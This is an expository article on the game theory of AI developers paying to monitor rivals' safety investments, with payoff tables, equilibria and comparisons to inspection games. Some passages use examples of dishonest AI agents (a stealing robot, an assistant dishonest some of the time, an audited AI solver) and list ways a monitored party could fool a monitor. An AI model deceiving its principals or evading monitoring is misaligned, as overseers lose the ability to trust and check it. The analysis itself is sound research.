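# Costly monitoring of rivals' safety investments in competitive AI development

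## Why a developer would pay to know how careful its rivals are

A company that builds advanced AI has to decide on its *safety investment*, which is anything it gives up, such as money, staff, computing power or time, to make its systems less dangerous rather than more capable. The best amount for the company may depend on what its competitors are doing about safety, which is hard to see from outside. Finding out takes money, time or access. *Monitoring* here means using those resources to learn what a rival has done about safety before choosing one's own level of investment. It does not include any power to punish the rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help work out when a company would monitor its rivals and how that would affect safety.

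Heads of AI companies describe their position in roughly these terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to get.

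### Safety against speed

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that testing, data curation and research into a system's effects take time and money that an AI company could use to finish sooner. The company therefore gives up more by being careful when being first is more valuable. An early entrant can lock in users who would find it a nuisance to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce hardware and researchers. In other industries, customers, courts and regulators discourage haste. Askell and colleagues thought all three pressures were weaker for AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm lands on people who never bought it, and a big enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for.

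In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, so delay also counts as a safety investment.

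Competition can increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. It finds that competition among the firms deploying a model generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. In this setting, the firm that deploys the chatbot pays for its own mistakes, and a firm that makes fewer of them takes business from the others. The paper does not cover catastrophic risks.

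A catastrophe caused by one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Each firm therefore has reason to cut corners, since its competitors would bear most of the expected loss. A firm also benefits less from taking great care if a rival may cause the same disaster anyway, and it falls behind in the meantime. Governments may face a similar problem. The trade-off between capability and safety can become sharper for a country that believes others are not taking comparable measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

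### Three ways a rival's care can matter

In a simple example, two firms each either take care or cut corners. The tables below give illustrative payoffs for one firm, in arbitrary units. Its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 4 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cuts corners. Both firms therefore cut corners and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. These choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate the idea with two friends who prefer different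 coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once they are together in either shop, neither wants to leave. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which they end up sabotaging each other.

The *value of information* is how much better a firm expects to do if it sees its rival's choice before acting, not counting the cost of monitoring. News about a rival's safety team is worth nothing to a firm that will cut corners regardless, so such a firm should not pay for monitoring.

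| Assurance game | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 3 | 2 |

With slightly different payoffs, the firm wants to match its rival. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, and it has two Nash equilibria in which both firms do the same thing: both are careful, which each prefers, or both are careless. A firm that doesn't check on its rival chooses based on the probability *p* it assigns to the rival being careful. Askell and colleagues' general rule is to compare the average payoffs of care and carelessness. Here care averages 4*p* and carelessness averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds two thirds.

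Suppose the firm thinks there is a one-half chance, *p*, that its rival is careful. Without checking, it cuts corners and expects a payoff of 2.5. If it could check first, it would match the rival and get 4 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 3. Checking is therefore worth 0.5. This value rises to about 0.67 at *p* = 2/3, where being careful and cutting corners have the same expected payoff. It falls to 0.2 at *p* = 0.9, and to zero if the firm is already certain what its rival will do.

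| Free riding | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 2 |
| Cut corners | 4 | 0 |

A rival's care may also make a firm's own care less necessary, for example if the rival publishes safety fixes that anybody can copy. The firm then wants to do the opposite of its rival. Askell and colleagues argue that trust between companies encourages responsible behaviour, but they mention in a footnote that such games are an exception, because a firm that trusts its rival more has less reason to be careful.

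The free-riding game has an equilibrium in which one firm is careful and the other cuts corners, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which firm does which. It also has a *mixed equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If each firm is careful with probability two thirds, the other expects a payoff of 8/3 whether it is careful or cuts corners, so it has no reason to prefer either and is willing to randomise too.

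With these numbers, looking at a rival's safety work is worth the same to a free rider as to a firm in the assurance game, but it can have opposite effects on safety. If the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, looking makes either firm careful half the time. Without looking, the firm in the assurance game would always have cut corners, while the free rider would always have been careful. Even in the assurance game, more information can reduce safety. A firm that is 90 percent confident its rival is careful takes care without looking. If it looks, it will find the rival careless one time in ten and cut corners as well.

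### Which of these games are AI developers playing?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the incentive to race depends on how dangerous the technology is. If nobody builds a superintelligent system, nothing happens. If one side builds alone, it either wins or loses control of the system. Building alone is therefore better than mutual restraint only if the chance of winning times the value of winning exceeds the chance of disaster times the badness of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 10 percent and an assurance game when it is above. This threshold depends heavily on the ratio of nine, which nobody has measured. One reader replied that for some people winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

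Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division from a different model. When risk is low relative to profit, each of their two firms prefers to keep developing whatever the other does. When risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, racing at full speed and holding back are both equilibria when the hazard is intermediate. Roussel and colleagues model states that either race or pause, and find that if the states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. Together, these results suggest that paying to monitor a rival is worthwhile only at intermediate levels of perceived danger, because a developer would race at lower levels and hold back at higher ones whatever it learned.

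The remarks at the World Economic Forum suggest an assurance game, but only weakly. Making them committed the speakers to nothing, and players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Amodei's worry about enforcement fits the prisoner's dilemma somewhat better. As the forum post points out, two sides in a true assurance game need no enforcement once each is confident that the other will show restraint, though that confidence is hard to establish.

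Free riding has less support as a description of safety spending. The closest recent treatment, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), concerns the timing of releases. It models two firms with similar technology, so that one firm's release reveals something about the risks of the other's product. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to release first. In that case there is too little early experimentation, rather than too little caution, but the same model also produces a race to the bottom. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms first release too early, then too few of them release, and finally none would release early even if they coordinated.

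When more than two developers compete, each also has to choose which rivals to watch. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who all push an unsafe activity towards a threshold whose location none of them knows. They all end up at the same level of danger, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. If that is right, checking the most reckless rival once should be worth more than checking the others several times.

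### Capability and care are different things to know

Much of the research on information in technology races concerns how capable a rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), for example, compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public, and finds that revealing a rival's capability has two opposing effects on risk. A developer that knows a rival's capability knows how close the race is, but not what the rival has given up for safety. It may learn that the rival is a year behind and relax without knowing anything about the rival's testing, or learn that the testing is thorough and still fear losing.

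A rival's capabilities are easier to observe than its safety effort. Outsiders can get a fair idea of what a released model can do by trying it. Safety effort happens mostly inside the company, and Askell and colleagues note that even people who understand a system's technical details may find its safety extremely hard to measure. Gan also treats sharing capability findings and monitoring safety as different policies. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Monitoring how much computing power goes to safety makes no findings public, so the contest continues.

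### Why a commitment has to be visible

The firm being monitored may gain too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows progress. As the number of firms grows, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed, and beyond a critical number the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

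In this model, a firm can sometimes do better by committing to more safety and a slower pace. If the commitment is convincing, its competitors slow down too, and everyone can be better off. In the paper's summary, commitment devices are among several policies that improve welfare "in some environments".

Gan's model gives a reason for the caution. When one laboratory holds back, the others' odds of winning rise. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but an extra month's lead may also raise their odds by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Near the point where all laboratories behave alike, rivals slow down only if the prize, divided by what a surviving laboratory keeps without winning it, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of laboratories. This threshold is 0 for two laboratories, so any prize is enough, but it rises to 3 for three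 laboratories and 8 for four. Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly 3, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint and only partly match a large one.

Either way, rivals can respond to a firm's restraint only if they know about it. A firm that does extra testing in secret slows itself down without changing what its competitors do. An announcement alone may not help, since a firm that planned to cut corners could make the same one. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* makes this point about states: a government that has not made its own AI industry transparent cannot prove that it is complying with an agreement. In that model, the side being monitored pays for transparency by building up domestic oversight. If it doesn't, any rival that wants to know how careful it is must pay to find out.

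### What the existing models assume about looking

No published model of AI competition appears to let a firm choose whether to pay to observe a rival's safety effort before setting its own. In the 2016 race model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which many of these papers build on, each developer makes a single choice, so the question of observing a rival's safety effort doesn't arise. In most later models, developers get this information free or after a delay.

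| Work | What a player learns about a rival | What learning costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A convincing commitment to safety | Nothing |
| Gan | One laboratory's commitment to a slower pace | Nothing |
| Tsoy | Safety investments from earlier stages | Nothing |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability, in some versions | Nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | That the rival has stopped, at once or after a lag | No fee, but more danger while waiting |
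| Choi and colleagues | Whether a released system was safe | No fee, but the waiting firm loses the advantage of being first |
| RAND | Whether the rival is complying | The watched state pays for oversight at home |

No firm in these models pays a fee to observe its rivals; the closest equivalent is having to wait. A firm that waits eventually gets the information, whereas a firm that declines to pay a fee must act without it. The closest theory of paid observation comes from economics, in models where followers must pay to see a leader's move.

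## A two-firm game with a paid look at the rival

The decision whether to monitor is easiest to study with two firms that act one after the other. The *watched firm* goes first and chooses to be safe or unsafe, without knowing whether its rival will look. The *watching firm* can then pay a *monitoring cost*, written *c*, to see that choice, or keep the money and guess. Either way, it then makes its own choice between safe and unsafe. In this version, monitoring always reveals the watched firm's true choice.

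The payoffs below are illustrative because no published paper on AI appears to model exactly this choice, though a few come close. Some companies in *Both eyes open* (2023) develop safely only if they see that a regulator has invested in good vetting, so they watch the regulator rather than each other, at no cost. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two laboratories choose whether to show each other their evidence of danger, so the decision rests with the firm that already has the information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival's internal capabilities become visible after a lag, which firms cannot pay to shorten.

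*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) is the closest match to this game. It studies AI agents and lets one player pay a fixed cost to simulate another and learn what it is about to do. Paying to simulate a program is mathematically the same decision as paying to see a company's safety work, and several of the paper's theorems apply directly here. Vardy (2004) had already studied the same structure in economics, in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*.

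In each cell, the watched firm's payoff comes first.

| | Watching firm safe | Watching firm unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Watched firm safe | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Watched firm unsafe | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The watching firm has the payoffs of the assurance game in the previous section, so it wants to match its rival. The watched firm is in a prisoner's dilemma. Being unsafe gets it 5 instead of 4 if its rival is safe, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival is unsafe. Only the chance that the watching firm will look and then copy it could make it choose to be safe.

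Monitoring is less useful with other combinations of payoffs. Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma would never pay to monitor each other, and two firms with assurance payoffs could both act safely without monitoring.

### What a look is worth

Suppose the watching firm thinks its rival is safe with probability *p*. If it doesn't look, it averages 4*p* for being safe and 2 + *p* for being unsafe, as in the assurance game. If it looks and then matches the rival, it averages 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *c*, which equals 2 + 2*p* − *c*.

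Before subtracting its cost, looking gives a firm a payoff *p* higher than being unsafe without looking, and 2(1 − *p*) higher than being safe without looking. A firm that didn't look would choose the better of those two options, so the value of information is the smaller of *p* and 2(1 − *p*).

A firm that would otherwise have been unsafe gets 4 instead of 3 if it looks and finds the rival safe, a gain of 1 with probability *p*. A firm that would otherwise have been safe gets 2 instead of 0 if it looks and finds the rival unsafe, a gain of 2 with probability 1 − *p*.

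As in the earlier example, the value is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it is also 2/3, so 2/3 is the *cost threshold*, the highest monitoring cost at which paying can be worthwhile under some belief about the rival. If a look costs more, the watching firm never pays. The watched firm's choice then has no effect on what its rival does, so the watched firm is unsafe. The watching firm expects this and is unsafe too. This is the only equilibrium, and each firm gets 2, though each would get 4 if both were safe.

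Raising the stakes has a limited effect on the threshold. Suppose the watching firm got −10 instead of 0 for being the only safe firm. The value of information would become the smaller of *p* and 12(1 − *p*), and the threshold would rise only to 12/13, or about 0.92. A firm can always protect itself from a careless rival by being careless too. It loses at most 1 that way, the difference between 4 and 3, so a look is never worth more than 1 to it.

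### Why looking every time does not last

Below the threshold, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to be unsafe and for nobody to look. The watching firm is sure its rival is unsafe, so it would learn nothing by looking, and the rival has no reason to be safe because it is sure nobody will look. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, give a short general proof. If the first player makes one choice with certainty, the second player correctly anticipates it in equilibrium. Seeing the choice would change nothing, so the second player won't pay to look, however small the fee.

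If the watching firm always looks, the watched firm gets 4 by being safe and 2 by being unsafe, so it chooses to be safe. Every look then shows the same thing, and the watching firm could be safe without looking and get 4 instead of 4 − *c*. But once it stops looking, the watched firm can be unsafe and get 5, which makes looking worthwhile again.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, using an investor, Alice, and a robot that acts for Bob. Alice can pay $2,000 to find out whether the robot will steal from her. If the robot never steals, she is better off trusting it and saving the fee, but then Bob has a reason to send one that steals.

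Paid monitoring can therefore survive in this game only if both firms are somewhat unpredictable. The watched firm has to be unsafe just often enough to make looking worth its cost, and the watching firm has to look just often enough to cancel the gain from being unsafe. Real companies can fit this description without deliberately randomizing. A firm might check only some of a rival's releases, and "safe with probability 0.9" might mean that nine releases in ten had proper testing, as long as the other side cannot tell in advance which ones.

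### Two equilibria with some looking

A firm that looks only some of the time also needs a plan for when it doesn't look. It can then be either safe or unsafe, and each plan gives a mixed equilibrium.

In the *trusting* equilibrium, the watching firm is safe whenever it doesn't look. It is willing to randomize between looking and trusting only if both give the same expected payoff, so 2(1 − *p*) = *c*, which gives *p* = 1 − *c*/2. The watched firm must also be indifferent between being safe and being unsafe. Being safe gives it 4, and being unsafe gives it 2*m* + 5(1 − *m*), where *m* is the probability that the other firm looks. These are equal when *m* = 1/3.

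In the *suspicious* equilibrium, the watching firm is unsafe whenever it doesn't look. Looking then gains it *p*, which must equal the cost *c* for the firm to be indifferent about looking. The watched firm gets 2 by being unsafe. By being safe, it gets 4 if the other firm looks and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 4*m*. The watched firm's two payoffs are equal when *m* = 1/2.

At a monitoring cost of 0.2, the three equilibria look like this:

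| | Trusting | Suspicious | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched firm is safe | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Watching firm looks | 33.3% | 50% | 0% |
| Both safe | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Only the watching firm safe | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the watched firm safe | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Both unsafe | 3.3% | 80% | 100% |
| Watched firm's payoff | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Watching firm's payoff | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2 |

The trusting column has these values because the watched firm is unsafe one time in ten, and its rival looks on a third of those occasions and copies it. On the other two thirds, the rival is safe alone. The rival's payoff is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if it trusts, and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 3.6 if it looks.

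The watching firm averages 0.4 less than the 4 it would get if both firms were always safe. Most of that loss, about 0.27, comes from the times it trusts a rival that is cutting corners. About 0.07 comes from the times it finds the rival unsafe and both firms end up with 2. Monitoring accounts for only about 0.07, because the firm looks just a third of the time.

In the suspicious equilibrium, the watching firm gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 if it doesn't look and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 2.2 if it does. Monitoring does very little good here, since the watched firm gets the same 2 as it would without monitoring, and both firms are safe only one time in ten.

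Kovařík and colleagues work through a similar example. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage it. An honest assistant would make a $50,000 profit for Alice and the company to split, while a dishonest one would take the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer simulate the assistant first. In one kind of equilibrium, she expects dishonesty and walks away. In the other, the assistant is dishonest 7 percent of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it. Compared with walking away, she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

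Their example has no suspicious equilibrium. If Alice walks away, the company gets nothing whether its assistant was honest or not, so even a small chance of a simulation makes honesty the better choice. In the safety game, a watched firm that is safe while its rival is unsafe gets 0 instead of 2. It will risk this only if it expects the rival to look at least half the time.

### What a cheaper look changes

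Neither monitoring rate depends on the monitoring cost. In the trusting equilibrium, the watching firm still looks a third of the time when the cost is halved from 0.2 to 0.1. It has to look just often enough to keep the watched firm indifferent, and the cost doesn't affect that rate because the watched firm doesn't pay it. The watched firm's behaviour changes instead. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulating player's strategy stays fixed as the cost changes while the other player's strategy changes linearly, apart from a limited number of jumps at particular costs.

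The watched firm's own payoffs affect how often its rival looks. If its payoff from exploiting a trusting rival were 8 instead of 5, the monitoring rate in the trusting equilibrium would double to two thirds, and the watched firm would still be safe 90 percent of the time. How often it is safe depends on the watching firm's payoffs. If the watching firm's payoff from being the only safe firm were −10, as in the earlier variation, the watched firm would be safe about 98 percent of the time.

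| Monitoring cost | Watched firm safe, trusting | Watched firm safe, suspicious | Watching firm's payoff, trusting | Watching firm's payoff, suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 5% | 3.9 | 2.05 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 20% | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 67.5% | 65% | 2.7 | 2.65 |

Cheaper looks raise safety in the trusting equilibrium and lower it in the suspicious one. In both equilibria, the value of looking must equal its cost. A trusting firm looks to catch an unsafe rival, so when looks are cheap, even a small chance that the rival is unsafe justifies the cost. A suspicious firm looks to find a safe rival, so cheap looks are worthwhile even if the rival is rarely safe. The last column shows that in the suspicious equilibrium, the watching firm is better off when looking costs more, because its rival is then safe more often.

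The watched firm gets a payoff of 4 in the trusting equilibrium whenever looking costs less than 2/3. It therefore has a reason to open itself up enough to bring the cost below that threshold, but no reason within that equilibrium to lower it further. Kovařík and colleagues find that their simulated player is indifferent in the same way.

If an outside body paid the watching firm slightly more than the cost of each look, the firm would always look, and the watched firm would always be safe. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because a player paid to look will want to put in less than full effort and keep some of the subsidy.

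The fixed monitoring rate also depends on a look having a single price. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, let the buyer pay more for a higher chance of an answer. As information becomes cheaper in their games, the buyer purchases more of it in some price ranges. In others, the buyer's chance of an answer stays the same and the other player moves to less exploitable choices. A company that can choose how thorough an investigation to commission may therefore investigate more when the price falls.

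### Where the two firms would end up

Both firms do best in the trusting equilibrium, so if they could talk beforehand, they would have good reason to aim for it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in all "generalised trust games", where both players would be better off if one could visibly commit to an action, provided monitoring costs are low enough. The safety game is one of them, since a visible commitment to safety would give each firm 4 instead of 2. The theorem doesn't show that the players would reach the better equilibrium.

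The no-monitoring equilibrium is much easier to stay in. The watched firm's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it became safe on its own, and the watching firm's would drop from 2 to 1.8 if it paid for a look. In the mixed equilibria, each firm is indifferent between the actions it mixes, so it loses nothing at first by changing how often it takes each one.

The effect of a small change depends on the equilibrium. If each firm gradually does more of whatever has been paying better, the firms are unlikely to stay in the suspicious equilibrium. When a look costs 0.2, the watched firm is safe 20 percent of the time in that equilibrium. If it became safe slightly more often, looking would become profitable, more looking would make safety more profitable, and both would keep rising. If it became safe slightly less often, looking would no longer be worth the money, and the firms would move to the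 no-monitoring equilibrium.

With a monitoring cost of 0.05, the tipping point comes when the watched firm is safe only 5 percent of the time. Cheaper monitoring therefore probably helps firms leave the suspicious equilibrium, although it lowers safety within it.

Near the trusting equilibrium, the firms' behavior would tend to cycle. When the watched firm is nearly always safe, looking seems wasteful, so the watching firm does less of it. The watched firm then grows careless, which makes looking worthwhile again, and carelessness is no longer to the watched firm's advantage. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) find cycles of this kind in a closely related game between inspectors and possible offenders, when both groups are very large and their members copy whoever is doing better. In smaller groups, chance eventually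 carries the system away from the cycle until everyone on a side behaves the same way.

Work on learning in a related game is not very encouraging either. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag study a game in which the second player sees the first player's move for free, but with occasional errors, and compare several ways players might learn. Only one, in which players continuously shift towards the best reply to what the others are doing, always leads to the outcome where the first player benefits from being seen. The rest can also lead to the equilibrium where being seen brings no advantage, and often lead only there, according to the published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*

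Curiosity might encourage safety. Young and Belmonte cite an experiment in which people paid to learn what strategy they were facing even when the answer had no effect on their own choice. If a watching firm looked more than half the time out of similar curiosity, the watched firm would do better to be safe, even if the watching firm was unsafe whenever it didn't look.

Two firms that start out careless and uninformed will probably stay that way if all they have is a cheap way to monitor each other. They would also need a shared expectation that monitoring will happen and that safety will follow. Safety is more likely if the monitoring firm is unsure what kind of company its rival is.

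### Rivals that are careful or careless by nature

So far the watched firm has chosen its safety level with its rival in mind. But some companies may be careful because of their founders' convictions, and others careless because they lack the money or skill to be careful. If a rival's safety is a fixed trait, the watching firm can't affect it and only has to decide whether a look is worth the cost. At a cost of 0.2, it pays for a look if it thinks the chance that the rival is safe is between 20 and 90 percent. Below that range it is unsafe without looking, and above it, it is safe without looking. Neither firm has to randomise, and lowering the cost of a look widens the range.

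Kovařík and colleagues cite two terms from work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen on AI agents. Looking can have a screening effect, which sorts good agents from bad ones, and a disciplining effect, which makes agents behave better because someone may look. If the agents' traits are fixed, looking has only the screening effect.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that some uncertainty of this kind is nearly always present. A look is worthless only to a firm that has no doubt about its rival's behaviour, and in practice few people are that sure of another person's preferences or rationality.

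In the safety game, such doubts can eliminate every equilibrium except the trusting one. Suppose a look costs 0.2, and the watching firm thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its rival is careful by nature and a 75 percent chance that it is the calculating sort described earlier. Even if every calculating firm were unsafe, the rival would be safe with probability 0.25, so a look would be worth 0.25 and the watching firm would pay for it. The no-monitoring equilibrium therefore disappears, and so does the suspicious one, which needs the rival to be safe only 20 percent of the time. In general, only the trusting equilibrium remains when the share of naturally careful rivals is between *c* and 1 − *c*/2. This is a stronger argument for lowering the cost of monitoring than any in the basic game, because a lower cost reduces the share of naturally careful firms needed to eliminate the other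 two equilibria.

Having some rivals who are careless by nature can also help. Suppose instead that 25 percent of possible rivals are careful by nature, 15 percent are careless by nature and the remaining 60 percent are calculating. Whatever the calculating firms do, the chance of facing a safe rival is between 25 and 85 percent, and looking is worth more than 0.2 anywhere in that range. The watching firm therefore always looks, and calculating firms know this, so they are always safe. Their safety doesn't remove the reason to look, because there is still a 15 percent chance that the rival is careless. The rival is safe 85 percent of the time, slightly less than in the trusting equilibrium, but the watching firm is never the only careful one.

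These results depend on what the watching firm believes about its rivals in general, and on the rivals knowing what it believes. A firm that assumed the worst of every rival would be in the same position as in the game without monitoring.

### What the look has to show

Kovařík and colleagues list several conditions for their results. The simulation must be perfectly reliable and capture everything relevant about the other agent. Only one side can simulate. The other side must not hand over fake code or change the code afterwards, and it must be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. Each condition has a counterpart among AI companies. For example, a firm could show its rival a well-staffed safety team and then ignore the team's advice, or it could cancel the tests after the rival's visit.

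Looking can also do harm if it reveals too much. In one of their examples, two people would start a business together as long as the password to the savings stays secret. If one partner could cheaply simulate the other's choice of password, that partner would steal the money, so the other refuses to take part and both end up worse off. Similarly, a developer might refuse to cooperate if a look at its safety work also exposed its trade secrets.

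The basic game also assumes that the watching firm sees what its rival actually did. Kovařík and colleagues consider a version in which a look reveals only the probabilities behind an agent's behaviour. In the investment example, Bob could replace a fully honest robot with one that is honest about 83 percent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after looking. She would no longer earn enough to recover her fee, so she wouldn't pay for a look. The only remaining equilibrium is for her to walk away.

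The same thing happens in the safety game. Suppose a look revealed how often the watched firm tests its models properly, but not whether it tested this one. The watched firm would do best to test two times in three, the lowest rate at which the watching firm would still be safe after looking. But at that rate, the watching firm averages 2.67 whether it is safe or unsafe, so it would do better to skip the look, save the cost and be unsafe. It therefore never looks, and both firms are unsafe. This suggests that a rival's general safety policy may be much less useful to know than its treatment of a particular system.

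A middle option can restore some of the benefit. Kovařík and colleagues let Alice trust the robot partially, for a smaller profit and a smaller possible loss. Bob then has to keep his robot honest about 88 percent of the time to earn her full trust. This leaves her enough profit to make looking worthwhile if it is cheap. For a developer, partial trust might mean slowing down a little instead of choosing between full care and none.

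### How this differs from an inspection

Much of this resembles the older theory of inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes these as games in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they have a reason to break. Economists and mathematicians have applied them to arms control, tax audits, fare dodging and pollution. The inspector wants to inspect only if there is a violation, and the other side wants to violate only if there is no inspection. Whichever fixed choices they make, one side would want to switch, so both have to randomise.

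In the simple case that Ishikawa and Fontanari solve, the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a successful one, and the inspection rate equals the gain from crime divided by the penalty. The trusting equilibrium follows the same formulas. The watched firm gains 1 by being unsafe if nobody looks, and being caught lowers its payoff by 3, from 5 to 2, so the monitoring rate is 1/3. The watching firm pays *c* to look and is better off by 2 if the look finds that its rival is unsafe, so the rival is unsafe with probability *c*/2.

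These formulas lead to the well-known paradox that a larger penalty reduces inspections but does not change the crime rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate, while the chance of aligned behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The paper also notes that laboratory experiments only partly support the prediction. Inspectors inspect less when penalties rise, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari likewise find that high penalties suppress crime when groups are finite and chance plays a part. The watched firm's behaviour in the safety game is therefore probably more sensitive to its own payoffs than the exact figure of 90 percent suggests.

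The safety game has an equilibrium with no monitoring, unlike the standard inspection game, because a firm that monitors its rival can't impose a penalty as an inspector can. It can only stop being careful itself. If inspectors stopped working, crime would rise until catching criminals was worth the effort again. But a firm that expects its rival to be careless can protect itself more easily by being careless too, and then it has no reason to monitor.

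Inspectors also do better if they can commit in advance. In von Stengel's model, an inspector that can commit to a random schedule gets the other side to act legally for as long as any inspections remain. Similarly, if the watching firm committed to looking slightly more than a third of the time and was otherwise safe, the watched firm would always prefer to be safe. With a monitoring cost of 0.2, this would raise the watching firm's payoff from 3.6 to about 3.93. The firm would need something like a standing contract with an outside auditor, because every look would find the rival safe and the firm would always be better off cancelling the next one.

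## The same game when the signal is missing, wrong or graded

In the basic game, a firm that pays to monitor its rival always learns whether the rival was safe. In practice, monitoring may reveal nothing, give the wrong answer, or reduce a complicated safety effort to a single yes or no. The payoffs below stay the same, and only the quality of the monitoring changes.

The no-monitoring equilibrium still exists under all of these changes, because neither firm monitors in it. The trusting equilibrium, in which the monitoring firm is safe unless it finds that its rival is unsafe, is more fragile.

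### Looks that sometimes find nothing

*Signal availability*, written *a*, is the probability that a firm learns anything when it pays to check a rival's safety. Suppose the firm pays *c* whether or not the check succeeds. If a check is as likely to fail on a safe rival as on an unsafe one, a failed check doesn't change the firm's belief about its rival.

An attempt to look is worth *a* times as much as a look that always succeeds, so the cost threshold falls from 2/3 to 2*a*/3. In the trusting equilibrium, a firm gains 2 whenever its look exposes an unsafe rival, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *p*). The firm is indifferent about looking when 2*a*(1 − *p*) = *c*, so *p* = 1 − *c*/(2*a*). The watched firm cares only about its chance of being seen, *am*, where *m* is again the probability that its rival looks. This chance must still be one third, so *m* = 1/(3*a*).

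When a look costs 0.2 and half of all looks fail, the watched firm is safe 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when every look succeeds. Its rival looks two thirds of the time instead of one third, because it needs twice as many attempts to see as much.

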